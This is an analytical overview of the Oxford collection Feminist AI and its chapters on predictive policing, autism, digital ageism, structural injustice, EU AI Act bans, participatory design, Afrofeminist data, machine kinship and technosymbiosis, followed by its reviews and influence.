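Predictive policing software may forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Johnson says Kerry McInerney's chapter, "Coding 'Carnal Knowledge' into Carceral Systems", is about predictive policing and gender-based violence. "Carnal knowledge" is an old legal term for sexual intercourse, and "carceral" means related to prisons. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the chapter's approach feminist and abolitionist.

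Some feminists might welcome software that helped the police to prevent rape and domestic violence. Critics use the term "carceral feminism" for feminism that relies on police and prisons to prevent such violence. Ackhurst (2025), in *Complexifying Carceral Feminism*, traces the term to the sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein, who coined it in 2007 after attending evangelical and feminist anti-trafficking meetings for more than a decade. Ackhurst also asks whether "carceral feminists" are more complicated than people assume.

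Police records are a poor guide to this kind of violence because many victims never go to the police. In a made-up example, two districts have 100 assaults each, but victims report 40 in the first and 10 in the second. A system that learns from these reports will rate the risk in the first district four times as high, although the danger is the same. If the police then send more patrols there and record ten more assaults, the next forecast will rate the risk five times as high.

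A reformer could reply that this is a problem with the data. Anonymous surveys might show that victims report 40% of assaults in one district and 10% in the other. Dividing each district's reports by its rate would then give 100 assaults in each. Surveys that are reliable for small areas are difficult to produce, but the correction works in principle. *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* (Ciston, Mann and colleagues, 2025) considers another reform, publishing the software's code. This would let outsiders see how the software uses the reports, but the data would still leave out the assaults that nobody reported.

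The reformer could also change what the forecast is for, for example by having a city use it to decide where to open a refuge instead of where to send patrol cars. *Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, goes further and proposes "Algorithmic Abolitionism", a policy meant to reduce both imprisonment and serious crime.

McInerney's abolitionism implies instead that correcting the map does not change the institution that uses it. If women in the second district stay silent because they fear the police, an accurate forecast will bring more police to their district. Many assaults also happen at home, where a street patrol is unlikely to prevent them. The publication Inquest, which carries a similar critique, groups predictive policing with licence-plate readers and social media monitoring as "carceral AI", meaning systems built to police, imprison and control people.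 On that view, the accuracy of any one tool is a minor issue.

The two districts show that reports are bad data, which many police chiefs would accept, but they do not prove the abolitionist case. McInerney's argument for abolition also depends on the premise that policing does more harm than good to the women concerned, or that something else would protect them better. This is hardest to defend when a woman is in immediate danger and wants someone to come. It has also been hard to defend politically. According to *Abolition by Algorithm*, support for abolitionist proposals among American liberals collapsed in 2021 after homicides rose. McInerney's objection applies less to a forecast used to direct money to refuges, provided that the police do not get the data.

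### Autism and whose word counts

The 2020 version of Os Keyes's chapter, "Automating Autism", studies how AI researchers write about autism when they discuss and design systems for it, and concludes that they often dehumanise autistic people. AI ethics tends to assume that everyone affected by a system is a person with agency, so it has little to offer people whom the designers do not see that way. Harrison values the chapter for correcting AI ethics' lack of attention to disability.

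Automated diagnosis shows why it matters whose knowledge researchers accept. A program that detects autism from videos of children would normally learn from clinicians' diagnoses. The clinician's opinion is then treated as the correct answer, and what autistic people say about themselves is at best further evidence. An adult with good reasons to think she is autistic has no authority to correct the program if it classifies her as not autistic.

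Better data would fix some of this. Clinicians have often missed autism in girls, so a program that learns from their diagnoses will miss girls too. More videos of girls would help only if the clinicians labelling them could recognise autism in girls. Keyes's main complaint would remain even if the program made no errors, because its designers could still regard autistic people as defective and build tools to make them act normal. Fairness tests cannot detect this problem because they compare how a system distributes its mistakes or benefits.

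Keyes can show only so much from research papers, which are evidence of how researchers think, not of what happens to autistic people who use the tools. A family that has waited years for an assessment may want automated screening even if its inventors write badly about autistic people. Some autistic people also cannot easily describe their experience in words, so designers cannot rely on self-description alone. Neither the demand for screening nor this difficulty is a reason to ignore the many autistic people who can describe their experience.

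### Digital ageism

The abstract of chapter 18, Nyrup, Chu and Falco's *Digital Ageism, Algorithmic Bias and Feminist Critical Theory*, credits them with coining the term "digital ageism". Two of the three had already introduced it in January 2022. Chu, Nyrup and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Ageism*, define it as age bias in technology such as AI, and describe a cycle that keeps it going:

1. People think of the old as ill and bad with computers.
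2. Designers therefore leave them out of research, and mostly build them products for managing their health.
3. These products collect data mainly from older people with health problems, so healthy ones hardly appear.
4. The data encourage companies to build more health products. Older people find little else made for them and use technology less, which seems to confirm the stereotype.

Chu and colleagues give evidence for several of these steps. They cite a survey of 17 European countries in which 52% of people aged 65 and over did not use the internet. In another study, software that rates the tone of text was 66% more likely to score a sentence as positive when it contained "young" instead of "old". The cycle also has consequences outside health. In 2017, hiring platforms including Jobr came under investigation because applicants could not enter a graduation year or first job before 1980.

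Ethicists had largely overlooked bias against older people. Chu and colleagues searched 146 documents on AI ethics and found that 34 mentioned it and only 12 gave it any context, often just a sentence or two. The book chapter also discusses medical technologies that give older patients less accurate diagnoses. Nyrup and colleagues use the work of two feminist philosophers, Sally Haslanger and Iris Marion Young, to explain the cycle.

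Better data would help more here than in the other cases. If a diagnostic system fails because it was trained on data from too few older patients, adding data from more of them should improve it. Age is also clearly a real property of a patient, while one might doubt that a "criminal face" exists at all. *Examining the technology-mediated cycles of injustice that contribute to digital ageism*, a later paper by Chu, Nyrup and others, looks for gaps of this kind in seven common collections of face images. But the added data have to come from new sources, because more records from fall detectors and pill reminders would only strengthen the link between age and illness.

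The cycle is a model, and nobody has measured how strongly each step drives the next. The link that depends on older people's lack of access may be weakening by itself, because someone who turned 65 in 2026 was in their thirties when the web spread and may well have used computers at work for decades. If most products for their age group still concern health, the stereotype matters more than the lack of access.

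### Responsibility when nobody broke a rule

Blame for such a cycle is hard to assign, because a designer who builds a good pill reminder has done nothing wrong. Jude Browne's chapter on structural injustice is about this kind of harm.

Browne starts from Young's distinction between liability and political responsibility. A court deciding liability asks who caused a harm and whether they were at fault. Young thought that people who take part in an unjust system can have a forward-looking duty to change it even when they are not at fault. In the anti-sweatshop movement, for example, shoppers who had never mistreated a garment worker pressed clothing brands for better conditions. In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, Browne (2025) uses Young to explore the limits of a politics that relies on liability, as most thinking about technology does.

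According to Harrison, Browne's example is "digitalized interviewing". Employers have applicants answer recorded questions, and software scores the answers. If 50 employers lawfully bought the same product, trained on the interviews of past employees, an autistic applicant who avoids eye contact could fail all 50 interviews, even though no employer intended this and each rejected the applicant only once. Browne's *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* also discusses credit scores and *State v. Loomis*, an American case about software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Leverhulme Centre describes a tool that Eleanor Drage made with computer science students to expose the faulty logic of products marketed as detecting a candidate's personality from their face.

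Often, though, somebody has broken a rule, because many countries' discrimination laws cover practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even if nobody meant harm. The rejected applicant may have a legal claim that is hard to prove. In that case, a right to see how the software scored different groups would help more than a new theory of responsibility.

Young's theory is more useful where existing law really doesn't cover the harm. Young thought that people's duties vary with their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. In the interview case, the vendor has the most power and could test its product on disabled applicants before selling it. The state can require such tests. This demand is fairly clear, although it turns part of the political responsibility back into liability. Citizens have the vaguest task. They might campaign or join a union,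 but the theory gives no way to judge when they have done enough. Young also gave victims of an injustice a share of the responsibility for ending it, which is a heavy demand on someone who has just failed 50 interviews. And a company could misuse the theory by saying that everyone is responsible.

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim point out that the approach combines an explanation of how social structures produce an outcome with a theory of justice for judging it. The explanation alone cannot settle which unequal outcomes are unjust. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) take AI fairness to mean working for a more just social structure, and they think AI systems could sometimes help. McInerney would probably not share that hope for systems the police use.

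### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned several practices since 2 February 2025. Three of the bans bear on these chapters:

- Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.
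- Nobody may use biometric data, such as a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some police work.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay many of the Act's other duties but leave these three bans as they are.

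The EU AI Act provides most of what Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov could want. It would bar European police from using Wu and Zhang's classifier to pick out future criminals, and bar anyone from using Wang and Kosinski's on individuals. Researchers could still build both, because the Act exempts systems made only for scientific research.

The law addresses much less of McInerney's concerns. Its ban on crime prediction covers forecasts about individuals but not places, so the software that ranked the two districts would remain legal. Tools that combine a profile with other evidence may also be allowed, because the ban applies only to predictions based "solely" on a profile.

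The Act does little about the harms described by Keyes and by Nyrup and colleagues. Automated diagnosis of autism is legal, and no regulator checks how researchers write about their subjects. A separate ban stops companies from using AI to exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in harmful ways, but it does not cover a product that merely works badly for older people.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace partly covers the job interviews Browne discusses. The Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer may not infer a candidate's emotions from their face or voice. It is less clear whether the ban extends to products that claim to detect personality. Software that scores only the words of an answer remains legal, but it is classed as "high-risk", so its makers must check their data for bias. The Digital Omnibus would delay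 that duty until as late as December 2027.

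## Proposals for building AI differently, and the book's reception

Sasha Costanza-Chock's chapter, the last in *Feminist AI*, has the most practical advice for people who build AI. The chapters on African women's data, kinship with machines and technosymbiosis propose larger changes that are harder to turn into instructions.

### Who takes part in a design

In an earlier version of the chapter *Design Practices*, Costanza-Chock (2020), like Wajcman and Young, argues that hiring matters but is not enough. Even diverse teams tend to picture a user from the dominant social group unless somebody specifies another. A firm that pictured all its users correctly would still have a financial reason to design for the largest and richest group.

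The dating app Tinder is one of the chapter's examples. In 2016, after pressure from users, Tinder let people put labels such as "trans" or "nonbinary" on their profiles. But matching, the app's main function, still relied on settings that offered only "man" and "woman", and nobody could search for nonbinary people.

Costanza-Chock suggests finding gaps like this with a chart that shows how much power the affected people had at each stage of a project. The horizontal axis lists the stages. The vertical axis is the "ladder of participation", which Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 for town planning. It rises from participation for show, through exchanges of information, to control over decisions. Costanza-Chock thinks very few projects would stay near the top at every stage.

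In Public Books' *Designing AI with Justice*, Costanza-Chock applies the approach to an AI system for reading X-rays and is "not ready to give up on machine learning", whereas McInerney rejects predictive policing. A hospital following the approach might ask patients and radiographers what the system should look for before collecting images, and give them a say in whether to switch it on.

Many firms use stand-ins instead of real users, such as "personas", which are invented customers with a name, a picture and a short biography. Costanza-Chock found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products. But there is also no study comparing personas with real users on the design team, so the case for real participation relies on reasoning and on stories from practitioners.

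Many of the stories come from interviews with 109 people who use technology for social causes, conducted for #MoreThanCode, a project that Costanza-Chock helped run. One interviewee described an iPad self-assessment for elderly people that failed completely, while a brochure did much better. Another had funded a tool to help poor workers claim a tax credit. The English version was popular, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese ones. The funder did not know whether the cause was delivery, outreach or culture. If it was outreach, better advertising might have been enough.

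Participation can also be a token, as Costanza-Chock acknowledges. Workers may keep quiet when their managers are in the room, and companies may collect people's ideas and sell them back as products. Costanza-Chock's answer is to put power and ownership in writing, with different jobs for different institutions:

- Design firms should sign agreements with community groups that say who makes decisions and who owns the result, and share profits and credit with them.
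- Funders should refuse to support a project unless it has a definite way of answering to the people it affects.
- Standards bodies should require tests and audits that look at combinations such as race and gender.
- Governments should pay for existing community design work and reward firms that accept community control.

Every affected group probably could not join every design team. Costanza-Chock points to disability activists, who won lasting changes through protests, lawsuits, the Americans with Disabilities Act and accessibility standards. An engineer who has never met a deaf person may now have to provide captions. This is a good reply where a rule can specify the result, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that gives advice on thousands of subjects, because nobody could write a rule for each answer.

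### A trial with news reports

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) put similar ideas into practice in *Reimagining Data Work*. They wanted a dataset of news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, labeled for good and bad reporting. A small team usually writes the categories for such a dataset, and low-paid workers apply them. Gao and colleagues instead involved 79 people from 35 countries, many of them activists or journalists, in both writing and applying the categories.

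Fifty people attended the first workshop, held in December 2024 in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers had given "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but the Spanish version became *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse these murders. Participants corrected the researchers on this and other points, and proposed a category for passive verbs that hide the killer. They disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime.

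The researchers stopped looking for one worldwide list and held separate workshops in Spanish and English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and they reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that gives software consistent labels for one context. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found it much harder to agree. A company that wants one set of labels for the whole world would have the same trouble.

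Afterwards, 28 people labelled articles on their own, an average of 15.5 each, or about 430 labelling jobs in all. The process took months, whereas a small team could have outsourced the task and finished it in a week. Some payments arrived late, and researchers had to advance money. Each labeller got $40, plus $50 to $150 for labelling five or more articles. If the largest payments went to those who labelled the most, someone who labelled five articles earned $18 per article, and someone who labelled 60 earned about $3 per article.

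On Costanza-Chock's chart, this project's line would be high for the categories and low for the budget. Although the researchers were committed to sharing power and considered asking participants how to set the pay, they decided it themselves because of limits on their budget and on international payments.

The study is weak evidence about the quality of any resulting AI, because the team had not built a reporting tool and did not compare these labels with ones made in the usual way. The conditions also favored the approach, since the participants shared feminist commitments and one of the researchers, Catherine D'Ignazio, was a contributor to *Feminist AI*. Participants did report learning things relevant to their work. One hoped that making the dataset would teach people enough about bad reporting that the AI tool might be unnecessary. A company that had paid for a dataset probably would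 not count that as a success, but Costanza-Chock could, as with the brochure that replaced the iPad.

One way to reduce the cost would be to let the affected people write the categories and a small set of test examples, then pay a larger workforce to label the rest. This would be much more practical for a big system, but it would bring back the division that Gao and colleagues want to end, in which some people decide what the labels mean and others only apply them.

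### Afrofeminist data futures

For African feminists, the problem often starts earlier, because the data do not exist or belong to someone else. Iyer, Chair and Achieng (2021) interviewed 20 feminist organisers and others from across the continent and held four focus groups for *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, the report behind chapter 20. They define Afrofeminism as a branch of feminism that builds its own theories from the variety of African experience. It treats colonialism as a central cause of injustice, alongside patriarchy.

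The people Iyer and colleagues spoke to both wanted data and feared it. A member of a trans movement said the movement needed data to be "counted or be accepted in society". But a record that makes a persecuted group visible to a health service can also make it visible to the police. Iyer and colleagues call this problem the "paradox of exposure", a term they take from D'Ignazio and Klein.

In many countries, anyone who registers a SIM card has to state whether they are a man or a woman. Yet according to one focus group participant, when feminists ask phone companies how many women have access, the companies say they lack the figures. A company could publish the number of women subscribers in each district without collecting new data. It would have to merge small groups, though, because a table for one village broken down by age might identify an individual woman.

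Iyer and colleagues imagine a future in which African women have privacy and "full control" over their personal data online. They contrast this with SafeBoda, a Ugandan transport app. Uganda's information technology authority found that it had disclosed customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses to an American company. Under full control, SafeBoda would have had to ask customers first. An AI developer would likewise need a woman's permission before training a model on her posts, and would have to ask in a language she reads. A Tanzanian interviewee complained that United Nations bodies never put their data into Swahili.

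The 2021 report's main recommendations for governments are to enforce privacy law and to set up independent data centres whose figures anyone can obtain and check. By its count, only 28 of Africa's 55 states had a data protection law, and only 15 of those had set up an authority to enforce it. Iyer and colleagues also want feminist groups to pool their data, and social media companies to hire feminists and consider sharing ownership of what they learn.

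It is difficult to make data open and also give women full control over it, because a woman cannot withdraw a record that strangers have already downloaded. As a compromise, the centres could publish totals while the women keep control of the individual records. Regulators would also need a way to measure progress. A 2025 session proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, offers a framework for judging whether national data systems are fair to women, as part of carrying out the African Union's data policy.

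### Machines as kin

Lewis, Arista, Pechawis and Kite begin from a belief found in many Indigenous traditions, that humans are neither the centre nor the summit of creation. If people can have kin among plants and stones, they may be able to have kin among machines. In the original 2018 essay, they work this out from three traditions:

- In a Hawaiian genealogy, the taro plant is the elder brother of the Hawaiian people. People tend the taro and it feeds them, which gives a model of mutual care.
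- The Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, and neither is better than the other. A record player counts as animate and a record does not. On this view, a machine can have a place among one's relations without first proving that it is conscious.
- In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that can speak and act. Computers contain materials from the earth, so anyone who forms a relationship with an AI also forms one with the mines.

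Harrison quotes the essay's phrase for its aim, "human-computational reciprocity". The Lakota argument has the clearest consequences for a developer. A company could find out where the metals in its hardware come from, deal fairly with the people who live near the mines, and keep machines in use longer. A regulator could require it to publish the sources, as American and European rules on "conflict minerals" already do for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold.

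An environmental campaigner could ask for all this without any idea of kinship, however. Kinship adds a duty towards the machine itself, and it is not obvious what that duty requires. Taro needs water and weeding, but nobody knows what a language model needs, or whether switching it off would wrong it. A company could also exploit the idea by selling a chatbot as a member of the family. The demand for reciprocity gives some protection against this, since a company that collects a family's secrets and gives little back does not meet it.

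### Technosymbiosis

Hayles also wants to move humans out of the centre, but draws on biology. In the abstract of chapter 1, *Technosymbiosis*, Hayles (2023) proposes the title term as a better metaphor for AI and its environment. The metaphor is meant to connect the growing power of computers with environmental crises, and to counter the assumption that only humans act intelligently or make meaning.

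Hayles's later book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) develops the idea. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview about the book on The Good Robot podcast, Hayles defines symbiosis as two species living in close contact. For example, a cattle egret feeds on insects from a cow's back, which rids the cow of pests. Technosymbiosis extends this to humans, other living things and technical devices. Hayles still sees individuals as distinct within these relationships, because evolution depends on individual organisms that strive to survive.

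Hayles also defends the claim that language models create meaning. Critics say that a word has meaning only if the speaker can connect it with something in the world, so a program that has never seen a tree cannot mean anything by "tree". Hayles replies that people get most meanings from how words relate to other words, as with "democracy", which is not something anyone can touch. A model finds these relations in its training text, for example that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

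Hayles accepts that a model without a body misses a lot, and says, for example, that AI cannot work out the height of a small stack of coins. This example is out of date, because models in 2026 can look up or recall the thickness of each coin and add the figures. That helps Hayles's case, since it shows how much a model can learn about physical things from text.

Technosymbiosis is flawed as a guide to action, as Hayles partly concedes. In biology, symbiosis includes parasitism, so calling AI a symbiont does not establish whether it is beneficial. If a data centre takes a town's water and provides a few jobs, a regulator still has to weigh the jobs against the water, though the metaphor may be a reminder to count the water. According to Johnson, the chapter more directly advises feminists to form alliances with people already working on AI, often men, and to influence the goals and assumptions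 of predictive algorithms.

### Reviews and free access

Johnson reviewed *Feminist AI* in July 2025 for *Tecnoscienza*, an Italian journal of science and technology studies, and called it a "true tour de force". Johnson finds the range of voices its main strength and thinks a shared interest in power holds the chapters together. Johnson recommends teaching the chapters by Rhee, Elam and Browne, as well as the one on physiognomy, and hopes the word "feminist" in the title will not put off colleagues who think feminist theory has nothing to do with their work.

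Johnson's main complaint is about access. At first, only three chapters were free: the film study, D'Ignazio and Klein on data visualisation, and the chapter on digital ageism. The publisher's early description of *Feminist AI* confirms this. The chapter on African women's data was behind the paywall, although its authors had complained in 2021 that African universities often cannot afford academic publications.

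All the chapters seemed to be free by the time of the review, and the publisher later described the whole of *Feminist AI* as free. Anyone can read it on Oxford's website or download a PDF. The licence lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source, but they need Oxford's permission to distribute an altered version, including a translation.

Kimberlyn Harrison's review, in a University of Texas publication, is just as warm. Harrison sorts the chapters into those that use history, those that criticise present technology, and those that imagine alternatives. This is a useful guide to a book that has no such divisions, and the four proposals above all belong to the last group. But she is too generous to the film study by Cave and colleagues when she says it "confirms" that the image of the male engineer affects the number of women in science and technology, because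 the study did not test that effect.

Harrison's quotation about African women's "full control" over their data matches the 2021 report word for word. But Harrison also credits Browne with a passage that calls technology companies "pseudo-nations" and links them to racial capitalism and chattel slavery. It sounds much more like Hampton's chapter on racial capitalism, so the attribution is worth checking against the book before quoting the passage.

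Searches for the book's title found only these two reviews. Both are favourable, come from sympathetic fields, and dispute none of the chapters' arguments, so they give little indication of how computer scientists or opponents of the book's politics would judge it.

### Influence

The University of Wisconsin–Madison Libraries include the book in a bibliography, which is the clearest sign, though a modest one, that people use the book itself. Most later work on the same subjects builds on the contributors' other publications.

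*Data Feminism for AI*, for example, extends an earlier book by Klein and D'Ignazio, so its success is not evidence of the Oxford collection's success. In *What is Feminist AI?*, Wudel and Ehrenberg (2025) use the paper's nine principles to evaluate AI systems. They write for FemAI, a Berlin start-up that certifies such systems. Their title is close to the collection's, but they don't cite the collection. They do cite an earlier book by Kalindi Vora and Neda Atanasoski, another contributor to the collection. The book's epilogue argues that there is "no such thing as a feminist AI".

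The pattern continues in 2026. Gao and colleagues cite *Design Justice* and *Data Feminism*, but their references have no entry for the collection under Browne, its first editor. Thiel's *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI*, which introduces a series of posts on African feminist approaches to AI, cites the journal version of Amrute's article rather than the one in the collection.

Iyer and Chair's ideas have also spread separately through the African organisation Pollicy. Pollicy's *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) came out of a festival with 25 participants in July 2023, three months before Oxford published the collection. Iyer and Chair later reviewed Bobina (2024), a Pollicy paper on data governance, in *Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*. The manifesto and the paper both follow more naturally from the 2021 report than from the chapter.

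Drage and McInerney's *The Good Robot* (2024) is best seen as closely related to the collection. It grew out of their podcast, where they ask each guest what good technology is, whether it is possible and how feminism can help. Hayles was one of the podcast's first guests, and Christina Gaw, who funded the Cambridge project, also supported it.

These few reference lists suggest that the contributors' other work has so far been more influential than the collection, though they are no substitute for a full citation count that includes citations of single chapters. The difference is not surprising, since the book reprinted several well-known pieces and most of its chapters were behind a paywall at first.
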